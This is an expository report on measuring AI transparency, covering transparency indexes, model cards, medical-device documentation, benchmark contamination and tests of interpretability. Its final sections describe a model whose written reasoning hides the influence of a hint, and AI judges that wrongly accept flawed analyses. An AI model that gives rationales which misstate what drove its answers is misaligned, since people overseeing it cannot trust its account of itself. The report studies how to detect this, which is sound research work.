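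If companies had needed at least one point in every topic in 2025, only IBM and Writer would have passed. AI21 Labs, which came third with 66, would have failed because it earned none of the five points for the properties of its training data. Thresholds like this make sense for a buyer or a regulator with firm requirements. They are less useful for tracking an industry in which nearly every company fails, because AI21 Labs and xAI would both fail despite their different scores.

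The other option is to publish the marks as a profile, without a total. Readers can then look up the facts they need and apply their own weights. But a profile is harder to report in a headline, and it puts less pressure on a company than ranking last does.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The ten developers in the October 2023 edition averaged 37 out of 100. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average of 58 for the 14 developers scored on the same indicators in May 2024. In December 2025 the average for 13 companies was 40.69. The highest score rose each time, from 54 to 85 to IBM's 95. In 2025 xAI and Midjourney both scored 14, the second-lowest score in the index's history after Amazon's 12 in 2023.

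Stanford CRFM's project site still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest. The journal version of the paper by Wan and colleagues is dated 2026 but covers the same edition.

The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and for Meta, 31 and 28. The higher figures are correct, because no other combination produces the published average. Stanford CRFM's site also reports that Meta fell 29 points from its 2024 score of 60, which gives 31.

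Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself, but in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, which could include information that was not yet public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha, new information accounted for roughly half of their points. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

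The three averages cover different groups of companies, and the 2025 average also uses a largely rewritten list of indicators. Comparing the same companies over time removes at least the first problem. Of the nine scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven lost points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Mistral fell the most, from 55 to 18, but the index had also switched from one of its open models to the closed Mistral Medium 3. Only Writer and IBM improved, Writer from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95.

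Six companies appeared in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023, with 54 and 48, and the lowest in 2025. Over the same period, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon from 12 to 39. The six companies averaged 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025.

### Which kinds of company score higher

Wan and colleagues compare several groups of companies. With only 13 companies, one high score can change a group's average a lot, so the table also gives each group's median, or middle score.

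| Group in 2025 | Companies | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5 | 50.0 | 32 | 26–95 |
| Closed weights | 8 | 34.9 | 37 | 14–72 |
| Sells to businesses | 4 | 68.0 | 69 | 39–95 |
| Sells to businesses and consumers | 7 | 30.3 | 32 | 14–46 |
| Sells to consumers | 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 14–31 |
| Frontier Model Forum member | 5 | 38.4 | 39 | 31–46 |
| Not a member | 8 | 42.1 | 29 | 14–95 |
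| Wrote its own report | 7 | 54.1 | 41 | 31–95 |
| Index team wrote the report | 6 | 25.0 | 22 | 14–46 |

Developers with open weights have a mean score 15 points higher than other developers, but their median is five points lower. The higher mean is due to IBM and AI21 Labs, and without IBM it would be 39. These 13 companies are therefore weak evidence that a company with open weights will also be open about everything else.

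The difference by business model is much larger, and it appears in the median too. Wan and colleagues classify a company as selling to businesses if it offers its flagship model through an API but has no mobile app, to consumers if it has only the app, and to both if it has both. They suggest that business customers demand more information because a company that builds a product on a model also takes on the model's risks. That is plausible, but all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. Among the seven companies that wrote reports, the four business-focused ones average 68, while the other three, Google, Meta and OpenAI, average 36. So writing a report doesn't account for the whole gap, although a comparison of four companies with three can't establish much.

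Writing a report seems to raise a company's score a good deal. On the full index, companies that wrote reports averaged more than double the score of those that didn't. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can meet only by making something public, such as its weights or its terms of use, and not by writing a report alone. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group is therefore somewhat more transparent to begin with, but its lead is much smaller than on the full index, so a large part of the full-index gap probably comes from the reports themselves.

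The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for safety at the most advanced AI companies. Its five scored members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their mean is slightly lower than that of the other companies and their median is ten points higher, but their scores are much closer together, ranging from 31 to 46 while the others range from 14 to 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the members coordinate their disclosures. All five are also large or well funded, and all have policy staff who can write the usage rules that earn many of the downstream points.

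### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing websites or editing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) profiles 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, could do general-purpose work without much set-up, and had either a large following or a major company behind them. The list has 12 chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent, five agents that work mainly in a browser or directly on a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

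Each profile has 45 fields, from price to safety test results, and no total score. Seven researchers filled in the fields from public information, without testing the agents. Each researcher covered certain categories for all 30 agents, and at least one other person checked every entry. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing, and "None" where a developer confirmed that a feature was absent. An index that only counted features would score the two answers the same, although only "None found" is a gap in transparency.

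The researchers looked for information on 45 fields for each of 30 agents and found none for 227 of the 1,350 entries, about one in six. Gaps were far more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Business platforms lacked 66% of this information, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%.

The individual fields are more informative than these totals. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability results, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others depend on another company's model, and a safety report on that model does not cover the tools, memory and permissions added to it. Perplexity's browser agent Comet, for example, gives users little chance to step in while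 it carries out tasks, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it.

A profile also works for readers the makers of an index may not have had in mind. A website owner, for example, might only want to know whether an agent identifies itself when it visits, which would be hard to tell from a score out of 100. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents have stable, published identifiers that a site can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

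Even so, the researchers do some ranking when they report that Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and that the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. Counting filled fields is equivalent to scoring them with equal weights, and it treats a brief mention the same as a full account. Some of the empty fields may also reflect information that the researchers missed, because developers had four weeks to respond to the entries and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

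### Medical products

Medical AI is a useful comparison because regulators have already reviewed the products. In the EU, these products need a CE mark, which indicates that they meet the legal requirements for sale. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products from 13 companies. They included every available product in risk class IIb (medium-to-high risk) listed in an independent catalogue in January 2023. Most look for disease in X-rays, scans or ultrasound images.

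Fehr and colleagues asked 55 questions about each product and gave 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial information and 0 for none. The score is the total as a percentage of 55. Vara, a German product for breast cancer screening, had the highest score, with 33.5 points (60.9%). SenseCare Lung Pro had the lowest, with 3.5 points (6.4%). The median was 29.1%. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, an earlier trial of the method, three tools scored 67%, 67% and 59%, but on a different version of the questions.

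Half of the 14 products had no public information about their training data. Only one company documented the harm that a wrong diagnosis could cause, and it called that harm negligible. No company described how it checked for bias after its product was in use. A doctor would usually have found no information on whether a product would work on patients unlike those in the training data.

The scores depend heavily on whether the company had published research. The ten products with open-access papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Papers counted only if they were free to read and had an author from the company. The researchers spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website because they thought few people would search for hours. This limit is fair for measuring what a busy reader could find, but some companies may have published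 more than the researchers found. One person gave all the marks, so there is no agreement rate to show how consistent the marks were.

The weighting problem arises here too. The questionnaire has 20 questions on ethics but only three on caveats, which are the patients, settings or equipment for which a product is unsuitable or untested. Full marks on caveats would therefore add only about five percentage points to a score. Yet a doctor may need this information more than any other. For example, the makers of CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, limit its use in children to those over four.

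In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence when it clears a device. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for all 691 AI devices that the FDA listed as cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. About three-quarters were for radiology. The researchers gave no total score and instead counted how many summaries included each kind of information:

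| Information in the summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Potential risks to health | 6.1% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4.5% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the European scores. Lin and colleagues read one official document for each device, while Fehr and colleagues searched websites, papers and databases and asked more detailed questions. Both studies cover only public information, so a regulator may have seen other evidence. A newer American review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers devices up to December 2025, but it looks for clinical trials and does not score documentation.

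Lin and colleagues also compared devices that the FDA cleared before 2021 with later ones. The share with an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, while the share with safety results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. An index of only these two indicators, equally weighted, would have fallen from about 20 to about 16. That small decline would obscure both the large improvement in reporting on bias and the drop of more than half in reporting on safety.

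## Disclosure about training data, computing power and test results

Companies disclose much less about how they built a model than about the rules for using it. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, they earned an average of 69% of the points for acceptable-use policies, but only 31% for data acquisition, 26% for computing power and 15% for data properties such as size and language. The average for capabilities was 40%, mostly because nearly every company publishes test results. Wan and colleagues give each company's results as percentages, which convert to these points:

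| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Computing power (of 9) | Capabilities (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
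| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even these low averages depend on a few companies. IBM earned half of all the points for data properties, and without it the average would be 8%.

### Training data

A useful account of training data covers where the data came from, how much there was, what it contained and how much of it other people could obtain. IBM gave the fullest account, which appears in Stanford CRFM's report on the company. IBM named four organisations that license data to it, which no other company did. It trained Granite 3.0 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. Excluding code, about 80% of the documents were in English, 2.3% in French and 0.28% in Czech. Someone planning a Czech chatbot could see from this that the model needs careful testing in Czech first.

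However, IBM counted documents before deciding how heavily to use each dataset. Developers often repeat good sources and use less of poor ones, so although 7% of the documents were code, code may have made up a very different share of what the model trained on. IBM followed the index's rule on languages, which calls for shares of documents, but these figures don't show the final mixture, which a researcher would most want to know.

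The indicator for "data replicability" is also easier to satisfy than its name suggests. A developer has to list the public datasets it used and any data that outsiders can get from third parties, and say where to find them. It doesn't have to describe data it made itself. IBM earned the point even though some of the datasets it curated are not public. Outsiders could therefore collect much of its training data but not rebuild all of it.

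Companies can also earn points when they have nothing to report. IBM got five of its 12 points for data acquisition this way, two because it does not train on customers' prompts and three because it said it had acquired no new data made by people. The first fact is useful to customers, but a company that trains on its users' conversations and hires annotators has to disclose much more to earn the same five points.

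Eight companies scored no points for data properties. Size was the most commonly disclosed property, reported by Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. AI21 Labs reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Disclosure may improve in future editions because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

### Computing power

The computing power used to train a model is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. A full disclosure also gives the type and number of chips and how long they ran. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate what a model cost and to check whether it is large enough for certain laws to apply. The index's nine indicators also cover energy, carbon and water.

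The figures are more useful together, because readers can check them against each other. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives an estimate of the computation used in training. For Granite 3.0 8B, this is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²), or 5.76 × 10²³ floating-point operations. IBM reported 5.66 × 10²³, which it calculated from the measured speed of its chips and the hours they ran. The two results are within 2% of each other, which is a good reason to believe IBM's figure.

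IBM's figures for hardware and duration don't fit together as well. It said it trained the model on 768 Nvidia H100 chips over 120 days, which would be 2.2 million chip-hours if they all ran constantly. But it reported 832,102 chip-hours, which 768 chips would complete in about 45 days. Long pauses or the use of fewer chips for part of the time may explain the difference, but IBM didn't give a reason. It still earned both points because the rules require suitable units and enough precision, but don't require the answers to agree.

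IBM also estimated that the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, including experiments, which is more than nine times as many as the final run for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the difference comes from training other models in the family, but IBM also used 37% of its computing power to work out the data mixture and 17% to tune settings. A developer that discloses only the final run can therefore leave out most of the computing power it used.

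Apart from IBM and Writer, the companies earned only 12 of a possible 99 points for computing power. Seven of those 12 were for naming the provider, and six of the seven companies said they used their own machines. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but no provider in 2025. DeepSeek scored highest of these companies because it also disclosed its hardware, how long its final run took and how it divided computing power among its teams.

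A company can score zero and still have disclosed something useful. Meta reported 7.38 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 4, but not the number of chips, so it got no point for hardware. It also got none for operations. But if each of Meta's chips ran at the speed IBM measured on its own chips, 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, the training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This estimate is rough, but far better than any an outsider could make from Google's answers.

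### Test results

All of the 13 companies except Midjourney published results from capability tests. This is unsurprising, because good results help sell a model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met the index's standard for letting outsiders reproduce their results, and no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

A score is hard to interpret without the code and prompts behind it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model. Its published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different software. Anyone comparing one of these scores with another model's would need to know which software was used to test the other model.

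Test results also depend on the format of the answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a test of whether models can troubleshoot virology experiments. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement in a capability that could help someone make a biological weapon.

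Even a reproducible score can mislead if test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model can solve 60% of such questions without having trained on them. If 200 of them were in its training data and it has memorized enough answers to get 95% of those right, it answers 190 of the 200 correctly, plus 480 of the other 800. The developer publishes a score of 67%. A rival model that had trained on none of the questions and could solve 65% of them would rank lower, despite being better.

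More generally, if k is the share of questions the model has seen, p its accuracy on new questions and m its accuracy on those it has seen, then:

published score = (1 − k) × p + k × m

The inflation is k × (m − p), which here is 0.2 × 35, or seven points.

If the developer disclosed the 20% overlap, readers could at least set limits on the error. At most 200 of the model's correct answers could be to questions it had seen, so it must have got at least 470 of the 800 new ones right, or about 59%. Publishing the score on the 800 new questions would be better still. That wouldn't be a perfect correction, though, because those questions might be harder than the test as a whole. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, think that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to end up in training data.

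To earn the index's point, a developer has to report how much its training data overlaps with each capability test it cites and explain how it measured the overlap. One common method is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. IBM missed this point but earned the other three for capabilities. It said it had not measured overlap for Granite 3 but would do so for Granite 4.

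Publishing tests so that others can rerun them also makes overlap more likely. In Esposito and Zhang's mathematical model, a question helps most to tell the best AI systems apart when its difficulty is close to what they can do and developers have had no exposure to it:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ peaks when difficulty equals ability, and exposure runs from 0 to 1. Esposito and Zhang conclude that test makers should publish their procedures but protect the questions in current use. That seems sensible, but it conflicts with the index, which requires open-source code and prompts for all of a company's capability results. A company that relied on well-protected private tests would lose the point, even if its scores were more trustworthy than IBM's.

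### Standards for reporting tests

One way to make test results easier to interpret is to agree on what a report should say about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose such a standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, in six groups:

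1. **Relevance.** The report explains which threat the test concerns and what results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and it gives a sample question.
2. **Construction and grading.** It gives the number and type of questions and explains who or what graded the answers, and how.
3. **Elicitation.** It names the exact model version, says which safeguards were active and describes how the testers tried to get the model's best performance.
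4. **Performance.** It gives average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty and any results under other conditions.
5. **Baseline.** It compares the model with people, or explains why it doesn't and offers another comparison.
6. **Interpretation.** It states a conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed.

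Under STREAM, a report gets partial credit for including the minimum on a criterion and full credit for including most or all of the detail. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test could score well if the developer described it fully.

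Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled any differences, and the companies could then comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many. On its best-described test, o3's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude's 11 of 23 and Gemini's 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

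The omissions could change how a reader saw the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show how companies reported in early 2025, not how well they follow the standard.

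STREAM is a checklist for documents that people read. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, has created formats that software can read as well. In Batzner and colleagues' format, Every Eval Ever, a record of a test has five parts:

1. Who ran the test, and whether they were the developer or someone independent.
2. Which model they tested and how they accessed it.
3. The settings they used, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers.
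4. The results, including what the numbers mean. A score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.
5. Optionally, the individual questions and answers.

Converters turn the output of three common testing programs into this format, and an automatic check looks for missing or invalid entries. The rules are deliberately lenient, and contributors can leave out settings they don't know. If two testers get different scores for the same model, the database keeps both. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, contributors can also display a score, with a link to the full record, on the model's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

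Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined these records with information about the tests and audited about 102,000 published results. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same thing, developers had reported none of these settings and outsiders had reported 16.6%. The typical test had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.

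Some of these gaps may exist because the software failed to extract available information. But the audit also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, which left nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Scores reported by only one party may be no more reliable.

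### What model cards leave out

Documentation matters most to people who build on open-weight models. They can retrain and change a model, and its developer usually can't see what they do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all of them (99.6%) had a model card and about three-quarters had some safety information, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular models were no better documented than the others.

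Chae and colleagues argue that the cards fail builders in two main ways. The safety sections often include only a warning that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that caused them. The cards also rarely identify which other models were used to develop a model, for example to generate its training data or judge its answers. Builders then can't tell where the model's habits came from, such as its refusal of certain requests.

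IBM's answers show why it is useful to disclose which models generated training data. IBM earned a point for saying that it trained Granite from scratch and that Granite does not depend on any other model. Under a different indicator, it disclosed that it had generated training data with five models, including two of Mistral's Mixtral models and one of Microsoft's Phi models. Someone building on Granite who read only the first answer would not know that those models had influenced it. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list a model's origins, the source of its safety training and its safety tests in one place.

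The researchers' evidence is better at showing what model cards omit than at showing the quality of what they include. They measured the depth of documentation by counting safety keywords, so a card could score well by mentioning many risks and explaining none. They also left out the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models because the cards don't refer to it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40%, but leaving it out was reasonable because a builder wouldn't learn about the policy from the card.

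In Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, 17% named insufficient documentation or learning materials as a challenge, compared with 27% for the cost of computing. But developers may not notice that a model card leaves out something important until it causes them trouble.

### Why companies stay silent

Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 indicators. Amazon said it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google said the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, saying that disclosing data sources could help attackers poison its training data, and that disclosing computing power could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues suggest copyright lawsuits as another reason. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, and a list of sources could help authors and publishers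 bring more.

The argument about reverse engineering has some merit. Google said that rivals could combine figures for computing power, parameters and data to learn about its approach, and the rule of thumb above shows how. Writer disclosed 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and about 4 trillion tokens. Dividing the first figure by six times the second suggests that its model uses roughly 50 billion parameters for each token. However, knowing a model's size is far from enough to build it. Details of data processing are probably more valuable to a competitor, and IBM disclosed even those, including a rule that removes documents in which more than 90% of the lines are bullet points.

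Data poisoning is a good reason not to publish an exact list of crawled websites, because an attacker could plant text on them. It doesn't explain why Google won't give the total size of its training data. A breakdown of the data by language would also be of little use to an attacker, or to an author looking for evidence of copying. Google and Anthropic both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft, so they are willing to disclose some things even about security.

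Wan and colleagues' main reply to these objections is that IBM earned all 34 upstream points, so the differences between companies must be largely a matter of choice. But IBM had much less to lose than OpenAI or Google. Granite 3.0 8B cost about $10 million, and IBM reported a score of only 8% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. Chae and colleagues note that the main safety-risk rules in the EU and California target models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. Granite's training used about one-eighteenth of the lower figure. Its weights were already public, and IBM advertises its careful choice of data to business customers, so its disclosure is partly marketing.

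IBM's answers also cover several versions of the model. The index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but the computing power figures are for Granite 3.0 and the speed test used Granite 3.1. IBM describes releases like 3.3 as updates to earlier models, so the figures for 3.0 probably cover most, but not all, of 3.3's training.

IBM's score therefore shows that a large company can collect and publish all this information, but not that a company at the frontier could do so without helping its rivals. DeepSeek is better evidence of that, because it was competing directly with the leading American companies when it disclosed its hardware and training time. Companies have also withdrawn information they once published, as OpenAI did with its computing provider and AI21 Labs with the size of its data. It is hard to see what either gained, since rivals already had the earlier answers. For figures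 that really are sensitive, companies could have an independent body confirm them, which is STREAM's solution.

None of these objections explains why no company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build the model from being told that 4% of a test's questions appeared in the training data. A more likely reason is that measuring the overlap takes work, and the result can only make a company's published scores look less impressive.

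## Tests of whether a system's reasoning can be inspected

A model can give a convincing reason for an answer even if that reason played no part in producing it. OpenAI's "Patient Opinion" test uses health questions and, judging by its name, adds the patient's own view to some of them as a hint. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hint shifts the model's answers, but the model's written reasoning gives a rationale that looks independent of the hint. OpenAI detected the hint's effect by comparing answers with and without it, but a doctor who read only the reasoning couldn't tell that the hint had mattered.

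Inspectability tests need a check like this on what actually drove the output, which disclosure benchmarks can do without.

### Removing what an explanation points to

Suppose a model puts the chance that a film review is negative at 90%, and an explanation tool highlights "dull" and "wooden" as the words responsible. A removal test deletes those words, runs the model again and measures how far the probability falls:

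drop = p(answer, full input) − p(answer, input without the highlighted words)

If deleting the highlighted words lowers the probability from 90% to 35%, the drop is 55 percentage points. The tester then deletes two random words for comparison. If that lowers the probability only to 84%, a drop of 6 points, the highlighted words matter much more than most.

This test's main weakness is that deletion creates unnatural inputs. A model trained on ordinary sentences may change its answer because the text has become strange. Random deletions control for this only partly, since losing "dull" usually damages a sentence more than losing "the". The test can also miss real causes. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word alone may change very little, because the other still expresses the same criticism.

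Researchers can also remove parts of the model itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model that they had asked to find security flaws in code. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a flaw, and replaced it with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to random patterns changed 5 to 11 verdicts, so the chosen pattern was only somewhat more important than the others, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

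*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), reduces the problem of unnatural inputs by swapping values instead of deleting them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. The researchers run a model on two similar inputs and, for one input, give some of the model's parts the values they had on the other. Each part then takes only values it would have in actual use.

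One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The method under test has to pick out a circuit, the set of internal connections that does this job. The researchers then swap everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

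Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would fit the other input, and m(nothing) is the value of m when the researchers have swapped every part. If m is 4 for the whole model, 2 for the circuit and −4 with every part swapped, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75.

A very large circuit would score well on faithfulness without explaining much. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeat the test at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average how far faithfulness is from 1, so a score of 0 is perfect. Random circuits scored about 0.7, while the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the sentences about names. On difficult school science questions, the best score was 0.18.

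### Planting a known cause

A good removal score doesn't prove that a method has found the real mechanism, because different circuits can sometimes produce the same answers. For a firmer check, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete the sentences about names using a mechanism they had chosen. Because they knew which connections were part of that mechanism, they could measure how often a method ranked a connection inside it above one outside it. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should score about 0.5.

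| Method | Planted mechanism (1 is best) | Same task in GPT-2, removal score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| A faster estimate of the same effect (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Swapping each connection separately gave the best removal score of any method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but it did worse than guessing on the planted mechanism. Reversing its ranking would have scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together, as with "dull" and "boring". Guessing scored 0.44, so small differences in this column probably don't mean much.

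Planted tests are limited because the mechanism may not resemble a real one. This test covers a single task that researchers had already studied closely. A commercial model learns its mechanisms from an enormous amount of text and may spread one calculation across many parts.

MIB also tests whether an ordinary model behaves according to a mechanism that researchers propose. For example, people add 17 and 25 by carrying a one, while 30 plus 47 needs no carrying. If the researchers have found where a model stores the carried one, replacing that value with the value from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. When researchers used DAS, the best method overall, to locate the carried one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of such cases at the most favourable layer. A similar test of where the model stores its answers to easy science questions succeeded 99% of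 the time.

The lower figure for addition is hard to interpret because DAS may have missed the carried 1, or the model may not add this way. A planted mechanism is artificial, but it's useful because it removes that ambiguity.

These benchmarks have also shown that some methods work better than others. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into readable features, did no better in MIB than the model's untransformed activity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a follow-up competition on the same benchmark, in which entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. More flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better at locating concepts such as the carried one. However, such methods can also find patterns that fit the test without being part of how the model normally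 works, so planted tests matter more as methods improve.

### Asking people to predict the system

A human prediction test measures whether an explanation helps people predict what a system will do. Suppose two groups of people study a model's decisions on loan applications, and only one group sees its explanations. Both groups then predict its decisions on new applications. If the group with explanations is right 72% of the time and the other group 60%, the explanations improved accuracy by 12 percentage points. The test must use new applications because an explanation such as "rejected for low income" reveals the decision it describes.

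This design comes closest to measuring what users need. The Geneva panel, for example, ranked the factors behind an answer near the top of its priorities, but knowing them helps only if a person can draw the right conclusions from them. The results depend on who takes part, however, and people can be confident and wrong. If a fluent explanation raises people's confidence from 60% to 90% while their accuracy stays at 60%, it has made them worse off. A test of accuracy alone would show no effect, so testers should also record confidence.

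People can also predict a model's decisions correctly from a wrong explanation. If a model rejects applicants because of their income but its explanations give postcode as the reason, people will still predict its decisions well wherever income and postcode are correlated.

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers often use other AI models as judges, but these can be misled just as easily. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis even though they had the code and a reference answer, while both human reviewers rejected it.

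Over the whole test, the jury gave exactly the right label to 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The human reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.56), but the jury agreed with each of them much less (kappa of about 0.15).

### Testing a model's written reasoning

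A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have three main ways of testing this:

1. **Add a hint.** The tester asks the same questions with and without a hint and looks for answers that change. If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in only 10 of those cases, the model has acknowledged the influence 25% of the time.
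2. **Cut or corrupt the reasoning.** The tester shortens the text or inserts a mistake, then lets the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps.
3. **Reword the reasoning.** The tester keeps the meaning but changes the wording. If the model then does worse, the original wording was doing something that a reader couldn't see.

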